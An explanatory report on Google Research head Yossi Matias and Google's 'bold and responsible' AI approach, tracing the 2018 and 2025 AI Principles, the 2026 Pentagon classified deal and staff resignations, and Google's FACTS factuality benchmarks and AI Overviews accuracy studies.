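# Yossi Matias on Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI

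## What does "bold and responsible" mean, and where did it come from?

Yossi Matias is a computer scientist and the head of Google Research, which works on algorithms, health, climate, quantum computing and other science. He taught at Tel Aviv University and worked at Bell Labs before he joined Google in 2006 and founded its Tel Aviv centre. His company biography, Google Research's *Yossi Matias*, also lists more than a decade helping to lead Google Search, where he worked on Autocomplete and Google Trends. It includes a Gödel Prize, a leading award in theoretical computer science, for early work on analysing streams of data. According to Globes' *Google Israel R&D head Yossi Matias moving to global role*, he took over Google Research in 2024, reporting to James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society. In the same reorganisation, Google's chief executive, Sundar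 Pichai, moved the remaining teams that build large models into Google DeepMind, the separate laboratory that makes the Gemini models. Google Research therefore contributes to generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) but does not build or release Gemini.

Google has used the slogan "bold and responsible" to describe its approach to AI since 2023. It uses "bold" to mean pursuing large benefits for people, business and science, and "responsible" to mean dealing with the risks under its published rules, the AI Principles. Matias uses the slogan in his statements about AI, but the evidence suggests that it came from other executives.

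"Bold" and "responsible" first appeared together, as adverbs, in Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, a statement of January 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT two months earlier, and Google had no competing public chatbot. The five executives who signed the statement wrote of delivering AI "boldly and responsibly" and listed nine kinds of risk, including systems that do not perform as intended, systems released too early or with too little testing, social bias, misinformation and harm to labour markets. They said the AI Principles put safety and the avoidance of harm "above business considerations". They also wanted Google's work on responsible AI to "help shape but don't slow down innovation". Those two aims would conflict if a safety problem took months to fix.

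Manyika took up that difficulty at Google's developer conference in May. Manyika (2023), in *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*, defined the approach as getting the most benefit for society from AI while dealing with the problems it brings, guided by the AI Principles. He acknowledged a "natural tension" between the two words but argued that a company can stay bold over the long term only if it is responsible from the start. He did not explain why, but the January statement contains a likely premise, that AI will deliver its benefits only if the public trusts it.

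Manyika's example was Universal Translator, an experimental service that dubs a video into another language and matches the speaker's lips to the new words. It could help people learn from lectures in languages they do not speak, but it could also be used to make deepfakes. Google built it and gave access only to authorised partners. In an interview with Marketplace that week, *Google's "bold and responsible" approach to AI* (2023), he said he worried about inaccurate, toxic or biased output, about deliberate misuse, and about wider effects that society does not yet understand.

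De Vynck, a Washington Post reporter whose article the Zimbabwean newspaper The Herald reprinted, traced the phrase to months of discussion between Manyika, Pichai and a small group of executives. The group included Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, Marian Croak, its vice president for responsible AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. De Vynck does not name Matias. The list may not be complete, but the same five people signed the January statement and Matias did not, so he probably adopted the phrase rather than helping to coin it.

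Critics told De Vynck that the slogan was either empty or contradictory. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney who had been a visiting researcher at Google, asked what it meant and said, "It just sounds like a slogan." Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI, said that Google's products, including its chatbot Bard, were already causing harm, and that large companies were calling for regulation while shipping products with little oversight. A Washington Post investigation had found that several chatbots, including Bard, recommended dangerously low-calorie diets.

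Manyika replied that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up", and that it meant doing useful things that benefit everybody. He added that Google had launched Bard on an older model that had been through more training and tweaking, not on a more powerful and unproven one. This deals with the contradiction fairly well, since ambition about benefits, unlike haste, is compatible with care about risks. It fits less well with De Vynck's account of the launch as a rush to catch up with ChatGPT.

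Johnson's complaint is harder to answer. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) explains the slogan as seeking to "maximize benefits and minimize risks", but in general nobody can do both, because the way to minimise a product's risk is to withhold it. A company needs a rule for trading benefits against risks, and Google's is in the AI Principles.

### The AI Principles of 2018 and 2025

Google published the principles in June 2018, a year of open conflict with its staff over military work. It was then working with the Pentagon on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Hundreds of employees signed a protest letter, several resigned, and management decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026).

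The 2018 text of Google's *AI Principles* sets seven objectives. AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy by design, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that fit the other principles. Under the social benefit objective, Google says it will proceed where it believes the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". For technologies with many uses, Google said it would consider how easily someone could adapt them for harm, whether others already offered them, how large their effect would be, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or a custom system.

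After the objectives came four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

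The entry on overall harm also requires weighing benefits against risks. The other three are prohibitions that apply regardless of the expected benefit, though Google added that the list "may evolve".

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the whole text of its *AI Principles*. The new version has three headings, "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and "Collaborative progress, together", and includes the slogan in its preamble. It keeps the trading rule almost word for word but drops the list of excluded applications.

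| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits against risks | Benefits must "substantially exceed" risks; under "Be socially beneficial" | Benefits must "substantially outweigh" risks; under "Bold innovation" |
| Unfair bias | An objective of its own, naming race, gender, income and other traits | One of the outcomes that testing and safeguards should avoid |
| Accountability | Feedback, explanations, appeal, and human direction and control | Human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms |
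| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight should align AI with them |
| Weapons | Excluded | No mention |
| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | Excluded | No mention |

In 2018, Google used the line on human rights to define what it would not build. In 2025, it used nearly the same words to describe what "appropriate" oversight should aim at, and Google decides what is appropriate.

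Manyika and Hassabis (2025), in *Responsible AI*, gave the company's reasons for the change. They wrote that AI had moved from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology that billions of people use and countless organisations build on. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", and wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, as the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. The growth of AI is a fair reason to revise a text from 2018, but it does not by itself explain why the company removed the prohibition on weapons, since a general-purpose technology can still have uses that its maker refuses. The argument about democracies helps explain the removal, because if democratic governments should lead in AI, a supplier that rules out weapons work in advance is less useful to them.

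Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, has made the most detailed objection from inside. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner recalled that Hassabis, who had announced the changes himself, said after the rewrite that "nothing's changed about our principles". "Both statements cannot be true," Turner wrote. He is right about the text, because although the trading rule stayed, three of the four exclusions had worked by taking some questions away from it. Turner also cited commitments outside the AI Principles. Hassabis has said that the 2014 agreement by which Google bought DeepMind kept its technology out of military and intelligence use, and in 2018 Hassabis, Dean and others pledged to take no part in developing lethal autonomous weapons.

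### Military work under the new text

On 27 April 2026 Google signed an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use its AI models for classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that a Google spokesperson had confirmed the amendment to the company's Pentagon contract. Hundreds of Google's AI researchers had just asked Pichai to refuse, in a letter quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They wrote, "We know that these systems can centralize power," and added that the systems make mistakes. The agreement stood, although a similar protest had ended the Maven contract in 2018.

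Most of what is publicly known about the terms of Google's classified AI deal with the Pentagon comes from an unnamed person who spoke to the news site The Information. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed that person's account. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The parties agreed that, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", the system is not meant for and "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, choosing targets or mass surveillance at home. Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that providing access to commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

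The 2018 list might not have ruled this out. Google could have argued that a general-purpose language model is not a weapon by "principal purpose". But classified networks handle mission planning and weapons targeting, so Google would also have had to explain why its model's "implementation" there did not directly help to injure people. Under the 2025 text, the company only needs to judge that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks and that human oversight is appropriate. The reported contract also relies on the word "appropriate", and without a veto, Google has little means of enforcing its own view of what that word means.

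Much of the staff criticism since has been about that gap. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that Google's governance was too thin for military and classified uses and that the company seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deploys its AI, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's report. In the same account, Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes compliance with its acceptable use policy and the AI Principles. That may well be accurate, but the 2025 principles exclude so little that a contract can easily comply with them.

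Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined Google DeepMind to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently, resigned the same month. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

Turner had tried to change the terms before the signing. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they never replied to Turner. Turner describes the deal as having no restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance, which is an overstatement if the reported clause is genuine. His claim that nothing in the deal is binding is better supported, since "should not" is weak language for a contract. Anthropic, the rival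 company that makes the Claude models, refused to remove its guardrails against these uses, and the department responded by designating it a supply-chain risk.

### The slogan in 2026

On 19 February, two months before the Pentagon agreement, Pichai built a speech to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi around the slogan. In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) told governments to act boldly, be responsible and work together, the same three parts as the 2025 principles. His examples of boldness were scientific and humanitarian: AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and AI forecasts of the monsoon that the Indian government sent to millions of farmers. Under responsibility he spoke of data centres and undersea cables for countries that might otherwise miss out, training for workers whose jobs will change, and SynthID, Google's tool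 for checking whether content is authentic. Most of these responsibility examples concern who gets AI, with little about what it might do wrong.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published the same month, has far more on risk. It describes checks that run from early research to monitoring after launch. In 2025, specialist testers carried out more than 350 exercises, attacking Google's own systems to find failures. A forum at Google DeepMind approves each model release, and separate expert reviews cover the products built on the models. A council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute get early access to some models. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, the post that introduced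 the report, Richardson and King (2026) called the AI Principles "north star standards" for research, products and business decisions.

The report's foreword also broadens the meaning of "responsible", describing responsibility as "not only about stopping bad outcomes" but also about giving people broad access to the tools. Google's public policy site likewise lists two aspects of responsibility, improving people's lives and reducing risks. The idea was not entirely new, since the January 2023 statement had put useful AI first among its responsible practices. But it changes the tension that Manyika acknowledged in 2023. If delivering benefits is part of being responsible, then holding a product back for more testing is less responsible in that respect, and Google can defend either an early launch or a late one as responsible.

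## How does Matias weigh AI's benefits against its risks?

In his interviews, his yearly reviews of Google Research and an article he wrote with two colleagues, Matias consistently takes the view that AI will do much more good than harm, provided that people take the harm seriously. He gives no rule of his own for deciding when a benefit justifies a risk. When discussing harms, he spoke of malicious users and existential danger in 2023, but by 2026 he was speaking mainly of whether scientists check what AI gives them.

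### The warning he signed

In September 2023 Matias was a Google vice president for engineering and research and ran the company's research and development centre in Israel. He seldom spoke to the press but gave an interview for Google's 25th anniversary. Wullman reported it for the Israeli news site Ynet in *Every young person should grasp the concept of artificial intelligence*. The interview took place in the week that the US government's monopoly case against Google Search went to trial.

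Wullman asked how Matias could help lead Google's AI work and also sign a letter that in effect asked the world to "hold us back". Matias answered that AI saves lives and helps in almost every field, and that this made it "too important to be left without oversight". He worried that people with malicious intent would have the technology too and that it might produce results nobody foresaw. He said he had signed "not because I'm nervous or afraid" but because society needed to act responsibly. He did not expect "existential dangers right around the corner", but he thought the technology was moving fast enough that people should think about them now.

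That position is coherent, because a distant danger can deserve work today if it would be very large and preparing for it would take years. But the position is vague about what that work should be. Matias wanted a global debate among experts from industry, academia and the public, but he did not say who should oversee AI or what should happen to a company that ignored its overseers.

It is less clear which letter he signed. Wullman described one in which over 1,120 scientists, researchers and executives warned of the "risk of losing control over our civilization". That sounds like *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune a week later that it had more than 1,100 signatories. The letter called on all AI laboratories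 to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

*List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of 1,377 names, includes several people from Google and DeepMind but not Matias. A blog is a weak source, and he could have signed later, since the letter eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. But the copy is longer than the list of about 1,120 names that Wullman described, so Matias should be on it if he was one of those first signatories.

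Matias did sign a different warning, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, where he is listed as "Yossi Matias, VP Engineering and Research, Google". The one-sentence statement, released in May 2023, calls for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Matias's signature on the pause letter remains unconfirmed, and Wullman probably confused the two documents.

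The difference matters because a Google executive who signed the pause letter would have been asking his own employer to stop work on its largest models. The extinction statement contains no specific request to any company, and Manyika, Hassabis and Croak also signed it. Matias's explanation also fits the extinction statement better, since he talked about oversight and debate and never mentioned a pause.

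In the same interview, he cited the AI Principles as evidence that Google plans for responsibility from the start. The interview dates them to 2007 instead of 2018, which may be his mistake or an error in transcription or translation. He summed them up as covering ethics, fairness, privacy and accessibility, but did not mention their list of applications, including weapons, that Google still refused to pursue at the time.

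Matias expected AI to disrupt jobs, but said the changes were very hard to predict and would "surprise us in both directions". He still sided with those who believe AI "will create more opportunities for us than problems", though he offered little support for that beyond the claim that AI would help doctors rather than replace them.

In his answer about Bard, Matias treated public demand as a reason to release a product with known faults. He accepted that Bard made mistakes, recommended that people check its facts, and pointed out that Google labelled it an experiment. He said that two years earlier he would not have foreseen that the world was ready to use imperfect AI, but "once you understand the world's thirst for this capability, you adapt". Demand is a reasonable justification when the product helps draft an email, because the user can see what is wrong and fix it. It is a weaker one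 when the product answers questions of fact, because people who ask a question usually do not know the answer and many will not check it elsewhere.

### The magic cycle

Demand also plays a large part in what Matias calls the "magic cycle", in which a real problem prompts research, the research becomes a product, and people's use of the product raises new problems. In Tech Brew's *This Google exec says we're in a 'golden age' of tech research*, from December 2024, he said the cycle was getting shorter, partly because better technology lets researchers combine ideas faster and partly because engineers have learned to integrate and test new systems more quickly. He again described a "thirst" for the technology, even in health care, which he called traditionally "conservative or slow-moving".

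A faster cycle brings benefits sooner, and it can reveal some problems sooner because researchers hear from users earlier. But it leaves less time to find faults before people depend on the product, and some faults take a fixed time to show. For instance, it takes years of follow-up to learn whether a screening tool improves patients' survival, however quickly the software develops. Health care is slow partly because of trials and approvals meant to catch such faults. Matias mentioned testing but did not discuss whether it can speed up as much as the rest of the cycle.

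Tech Brew also asked Matias how he decides where to put resources. He said he looks at both the impact a project would have if it succeeded and his teams' ability to achieve it. He didn't mention risk, perhaps because his example was flood forecasting, which has little potential for misuse. By those two criteria alone, a dangerous project would rank as highly as a safe one with equal benefits, so dangerous projects would have to be screened out separately. Google uses its AI Principles and the reviews based on them for this.

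### The 2025 article

Matias gave his fullest account of AI's risks in *AI's Capabilities Make It a Powerful Tool for Driving Societal Impact* (Matias, Hassidim and Nelson, 2025), though the article is mostly about AI's promises. It appeared in April 2025 in The Bridge, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering, in an issue about the promises and risks of AI. He wrote it with Avinatan Hassidim, a vice president at Google Research, and Philip Nelson, a director of engineering there.

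They named four "legitimate concerns" near the start: hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias, privacy and security. Later they added energy use, writing that generative AI in particular often needs a lot of energy and that the remedy is more efficient models and hardware.

The article gives figures for AI's benefits but none for its risks. In a trial with American Airlines, AI forecasts helped pilots on 70 flights avoid air where condensation trails form, reducing the trails by 54 per cent. Pilot projects on traffic-light timing suggested up to 30 per cent fewer stops and a 10 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions. The article does not say how much energy generative AI consumes. It correctly notes that the traffic and aviation systems need little power themselves, so these projects can be worthwhile however much energy chatbots use. But readers cannot judge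 whether AI as a whole helps or hurts the climate without a figure for generative AI's energy use.

The remedies are more specific in medicine and education than elsewhere. Matias and colleagues wanted developers to test health tools in real clinics, under the guidance of medical partners and with patients of varied backgrounds. They also wanted datasets that reflect the whole population, and methods for checking whether a tool works for groups whose health is already worse. For products that children use, they wrote that technology companies have a responsibility to consult child safety experts, test rigorously and provide resources for responsible use. They called the conversation between physician and patient a lasting "cornerstone of medicine" and wrote that nothing can replace the relationship between teacher and student.

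These measures are sensible and suit the harms they were meant to address. If a skin-disease model performs badly on dark skin, a more varied dataset and a trial in a mixed population will probably expose the problem. The article contains no comparable remedy for security, only a general commitment to design, testing and monitoring.

The authors then wrote that society would benefit from "putting checks and regulations in place". This is a little firmer than Matias's position in 2023, when he asked for oversight without mentioning law. It is still hard to test, because the authors did not name a law they supported or say whether regulators should be able to block a product before its release. A general call for regulation commits a company to very little, since most of the disagreement is about particular rules.

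### His wording and Google's

When Matias writes about policy, he tends to use Google's language, and his wording changed when the company's did. Matias (2024) ended *Google Research 2024*, his review of the year, by saying that partnerships let his teams apply their work responsibly, in line with Google's "core responsible AI principles". He picked out two, that research should uphold "the highest standards of scientific excellence" and be "socially beneficial". Both were among the seven objectives in the 2018 version of the principles.

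Ten weeks after Google replaced that text, the article in The Bridge described AI "developed and deployed boldly, responsibly, and collaboratively", which follows the new text's three headings in order. Its list of safeguards is also close to Google's. It includes "due diligence and feedback mechanisms", testing and monitoring, and the avoidance of unfair bias, but leaves out Google's references to human oversight and human rights. These were probably left out for brevity, since the article elsewhere describes medical professionals overseeing AI. It does not mention that Google had changed its principles or dropped the ban on weapons.

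This is weak evidence about what Matias believes, because a vice president describing his employer's policy will normally use its approved language. The match shows that he was giving Google's position in these passages, but not that he lacked a view of his own or wanted the exclusions removed.

There is also little evidence that Matias's views are independent of Google's. The extinction statement is the most alarming text with his name on it, but three of the five executives who set out Google's approach in January 2023 signed it too. A public disagreement with Google over a product, contract or rule would be better evidence, but none of these interviews and articles contains one.

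### Researchers and their tools

By late 2025 Matias was more confident about jobs, at least in his own field. At a Google event, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him whether AI would eventually replace human researchers. Matias replied, "We're going to need many more researchers in all disciplines" (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google Research Head Yossi Matias*). He argued that fewer would be enough only if scientists had already answered nearly all their questions, but that they understand only a tiny part of what they need to. He cited AlphaFold as evidence, saying that more people work on proteins now than before it existed and that they use its predictions to pursue bigger questions.

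Kantrowitz thought the argument worth considering but noted that Matias has an incentive to make it. The argument also has a gap, because an endless supply of questions creates demand for human researchers only while people are needed to answer them. AlphaFold took over one well-defined task and left the rest of biology to biologists. A system that can review the literature, propose hypotheses and build models takes over much more of the job, so experience with AlphaFold is a poor guide to how such a system will affect researchers.

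Google Research was building such systems. In his December review, *Google Research 2025*, Matias (2025) looked forward to every scientist having a team of AI assistants that investigate thousands of possible solutions at once. He wrote that the magic cycle was "accelerating significantly", helped by stronger models and AI agents that support scientific work, and he promised to keep advancing AI "in a bold and responsible way". He called AI an "amplifier of human ingenuity", as he had with Kantrowitz.

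The December review discusses accuracy and privacy at length, but it presents self-improving AI, a contested idea, only as an opportunity. It says that Nested Learning, a method meant to stop a model from losing old skills as it learns new ones, could help build "more capable, self-improving AI". In context, that may mean little more than a model that keeps learning after its initial training. Even so, Matias did not mention that developers can be less sure how a system will behave if it changes after they test it, or that self-improvement is central to many arguments about how people could lose control of AI.

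Matias returned to the subject of human judgment in *Head of Google Research*, a June 2026 interview with CTech, the English-language site of the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Google had just launched three research tools. One summarises scientific literature, and another generates and ranks hypotheses. The third is for problems where a computer can score each attempt, and it searches thousands of candidate models for the one that scores best. Matias expected every researcher and research student to have a "virtual lab" that does much of the work they do now, with the researcher as "something like a facilitator".

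Matias's main safeguard was verification. He told CTech that when AI can generate endless hypotheses, the ability to test them matters more, and he wanted "strict discipline" about testing. He called the scientific method one of humanity's most important achievements and said that "there must be no cracks in it".

This is good advice about error, but it will be hard to follow if hypotheses multiply faster than laboratories can test them, because a person or program must then choose which ones to test. The scoring tool poses a related problem because it will find whatever does best on the chosen measure. A badly chosen measure therefore produces a model that scores well but is wrong. A person has to notice the error, which supports Matias's view that human judgment remains necessary.

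Verification protects much less against misuse. If an experiment confirms that a new compound is highly toxic, the finding is reliable but also dangerous. In 2023 Matias named malicious users as a reason for oversight, but he did not mention them to CTech, which asked about scientific productivity and careers.

CTech also asked what advantage a senior scientist would keep over someone with a master's degree and the same tools. Matias answered that research would move on to complex problems that the systems "cannot solve alone", where people must define the question, and that the human role was "greater than ever". This claim depends on which problems AI cannot solve alone, and by his own account those change, since protein folding was once work for people with doctorates. He may be right that there will always be harder problems, but he did not explain why people would keep the lead on them.

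### Risks he leaves out

Matias's reviews, article and interviews from December 2024 onwards do not discuss loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. They also leave out military use, mass surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies or governments. Job losses come up only because interviewers asked about researchers. The omission of loss of control is most noticeable in The Bridge, because that issue was partly about risk and Matias had signed the extinction statement less than two years before. The CTech interview does not mention Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon, which came about two months earlier.

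His silence does not show what he thinks about any of this. A yearly review presents an organisation's achievements, and an interview covers what the interviewer asks. Questions about controlling the most capable models are also more naturally ones for Google DeepMind, which builds them. Matias may still think, as he said in 2023, that existential danger is not close but deserves attention now. Or he may have become less worried, or more worried and less free to say so.

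## What does Google Research do to make AI accurate, fair and private?

Google Research does less of the company's responsible AI work than it used to. In April 2023, Google listed responsible AI among Google Research's subjects. A year later, the reorganisation that put Matias in charge of Google Research moved its responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind. Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the move would bring those teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, a central group where Google was investing in more testing.

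Matias kept charge of three areas: computing systems, including quantum computers; the foundations of machine learning and algorithms; and applied science and society. His teams still study accuracy, fairness and privacy, often with Google DeepMind, but he does not run the teams that apply such research to Gemini.

The move could have helped or hurt, because specialists who sit beside the model builders can catch faults earlier but also report to the managers who have to ship the model. Pichai wanted accurate and trustworthy products, but also wanted the company to work faster. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over daily management of Google DeepMind from Hassabis.

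### How Google tests accuracy

Google's main tests of factuality (how accurate a model's statements are) share the name FACTS. Google Research, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data science platform, developed them together, and Matias was one of the sponsors. The first, FACTS Grounding, appeared in December 2024 and tests whether a model's answer keeps to a source document.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a model's answers are supported by a given document. Hired writers produced 1,719 tasks, each with a document, a request to summarize it or answer a question, for example, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. A model writes a long answer, which three other models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then judge. A judge fails the whole answer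 if a single claim lacks support in the document.

Under that rule alone, a model could score well by saying almost nothing. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges", which the document would support. So the judges also check whether the answer addresses the request, and an answer fails if all three agree that it does not. The final score is the average of the three judges' pass rates.

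Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental ranked first of nine models on FACTS with 83.6 per cent, so about one answer in six failed. In his 2024 review, Matias quoted that score alongside a hallucination rate below 2 per cent on Vectara's leaderboard. Both figures can be right because Vectara tests only summaries, while FACTS includes other kinds of request and fails a long answer for one bad sentence.

The judges are also fairly inaccurate. Jacovi and colleagues compared them with human labels on about 400 answers and found that Gemini passed 56 per cent of the answers that people had marked as unsupported, Claude 45 per cent and GPT-4o 32 per cent. The judges also failed between 5 and 17 per cent of the good answers, so the errors partly cancel out in the average. Models rated their own answers about 3 per cent higher than those of other models, which is why the test uses judges from three companies.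 With errors this large, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better, and Gemini 2.0 led the next model by 0.7 points.

### Why 83.6 and 68.8 cannot be compared

A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) added three tests to Google's original one and averaged the four results into a "FACTS Score". Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, scored 68.8, the highest of the 15 models tested.

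| Test | What the model has to do | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Write a long answer that a given document supports | 74.2 | 69.0 |
| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Parametric | Recall a fact from training, without searching | 63.2 | 76.4 |
| Search | Find a fact with a web search tool | 63.9 | 83.8 |
| FACTS Score | Average of the four | 62.1 | 68.8 |

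In the image test, an answer must cover the essential facts on a human-written list and contradict nothing. The questions in the recall and search tests have short correct answers, and a Gemini model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

The fall from 83.6 to 68.8 does not mean that Google's models got worse, because the first number comes from one test and the second from four. The two Grounding scores, 83.6 and 69.0, are not comparable either, because Cheng and colleagues kept the same tasks but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and changed the judges' instructions.

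The two columns of the table are comparable. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor at recalling and finding facts, but it scored about five points lower on grounding, which means keeping to a document. The margin of error on each score is about two points. Matias called Gemini 3 "our most capable and factual LLM yet", which is correct for the average of the four tests but not for grounding.

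Cheng and colleagues made the tests hard on purpose, so that models would have room to improve, so a score of 68.8 doesn't mean that Gemini gets almost a third of everyday questions wrong. They kept only recall questions that five other models had all failed to answer, and threw out search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching.

A more serious problem is that the headline score gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes guessing the best strategy, and they also publish how often each model declined to answer. Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1.4 per cent of the recall questions, and roughly 22 per cent of its responses were wrong. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, declined 68 per cent. It scored 16 for accuracy, but only about 16 per cent of its responses were wrong. In the search test, Gemini 3 Pro was wrong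 on about 12 per cent of questions and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on about 8 per cent, though Claude also answered fewer correctly.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Gemini would be the better choice for a pub quiz. For the dose of a medicine, a model that answers "I don't know" more often may be safer than one that gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

Google also designed, sponsored and partly marked a contest that its own model won. There are some protections against bias. Cheng and colleagues tried a mixed panel of Gemini, OpenAI and Grok models as markers for the recall test and got the same rankings. Kaggle keeps about half the questions secret and runs the tests itself, according to Google DeepMind (2025), though Google owns Kaggle.

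The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI leaderboards, reported that by 25 March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked first on Grounding with 76.2 per cent, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on Search with 85.6 per cent and on Parametric with 78.9 per cent. Both companies have released newer models since, so these rankings are probably out of date.

### Why models get facts wrong

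A benchmark counts errors but does not explain them. Google Research has worked on three possible explanations, which Matias summarised in his 2025 review.

One reason a model gives a wrong answer is that it did not have the information. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. If the answer is wrong, the search may have missed the right document, or the model may have misread a good one. A better search engine would fix only the first fault. The work on "sufficient context" separates these cases by whether the retrieved material is enough to answer the question. Matias reports that it is possible to tell when a model has enough information to answer correctly.

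This result supported a re-ranker in Vertex AI, Google's service for companies that build their own AI systems. The re-ranker puts the most useful documents first. Matias says that it improved retrieval and accuracy, but he gives no figures. Detecting insufficient context helps only if the system then acts on it, such as by searching again or declining to answer.

The model may also have the fact but not express it. Google Research proposed a framework for testing whether models hold more factual knowledge in their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than they express in their answers. The FACTS recall test cannot detect this, because it scores only what the model writes. More training data may help a model that never learned a fact, but a model that learned it and fails to produce it needs a better way of choosing among its possible answers. A year earlier, Matias's teams had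 used language models to describe in words what other models represent internally, hoping to find and correct hallucinations.

The third line of work concerns how models express uncertainty. Models will always make some mistakes, but a mistake does less damage if the answer includes a caveat such as "I'm not sure, but I think". In his 2024 review, Matias wrote that his teams had evaluated how well current models convey their uncertainty and that the results demonstrated "the need for better alignment", meaning that the models' wording did not match their actual uncertainty well enough. His teams studied the subject again in 2025.

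The FACTS results suggest that the problem remained in December 2025, at least for Gemini. It failed more than a fifth of one set of questions but declined to answer only about one in seventy, so it signalled little doubt. The headline score may make this worse, because a developer who trains for it has no reason to teach the model to decline questions.

### Can users be confident in Google's answers?

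Matias wrote in the same 2025 review that users "can be confident" that several Google products provide "outputs grounded in world knowledge". He named the Gemini app, Vertex AI, AI Mode and AI Overviews (the AI-generated summaries above ordinary search results).

The phrase "world knowledge" makes the claim vague. In FACTS Grounding, an answer is grounded if a particular document supports every claim in it, which anyone can check by reading the document. There is no equivalent check for world knowledge in general. If Matias meant only that the products draw on facts from training and the web, the same is true of nearly every chatbot. If he meant that people can rely on the answers, a score of 68.8 is weak support, even allowing for the deliberately hard questions.

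Tests of the products themselves are better evidence. The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to check AI Overviews on 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85 to 91 per cent, according to the Times story, which the Miami Herald reprinted.

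Over the same period, the answers became harder to verify. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the linked sources did not confirm 37 per cent of the correct answers in the first round and 56 per cent in the second. Together with the accuracy figures, this means that the share of all answers that were both correct and verifiable from the links fell from about 54 per cent to about 40 per cent. This fits the FACTS results, where Gemini 3 Pro also scored higher than its predecessor on factual knowledge but lower on keeping to its sources.

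Google replied that the study had "serious holes". The study is limited because it used SimpleQA, which is a benchmark rather than a sample of what people search for. The Decoder also points out that the study did not test whether ordinary search results would have served people better. An error rate of 9 per cent might still be an improvement on the first web page someone clicks.

A larger academic study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), covered 55,393 queries in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 separate claims against the pages that Google cited for them. The cited pages did not support 11 per cent of the claims, mostly because of omissions. An unsupported claim may still be true, so this is not an error rate.

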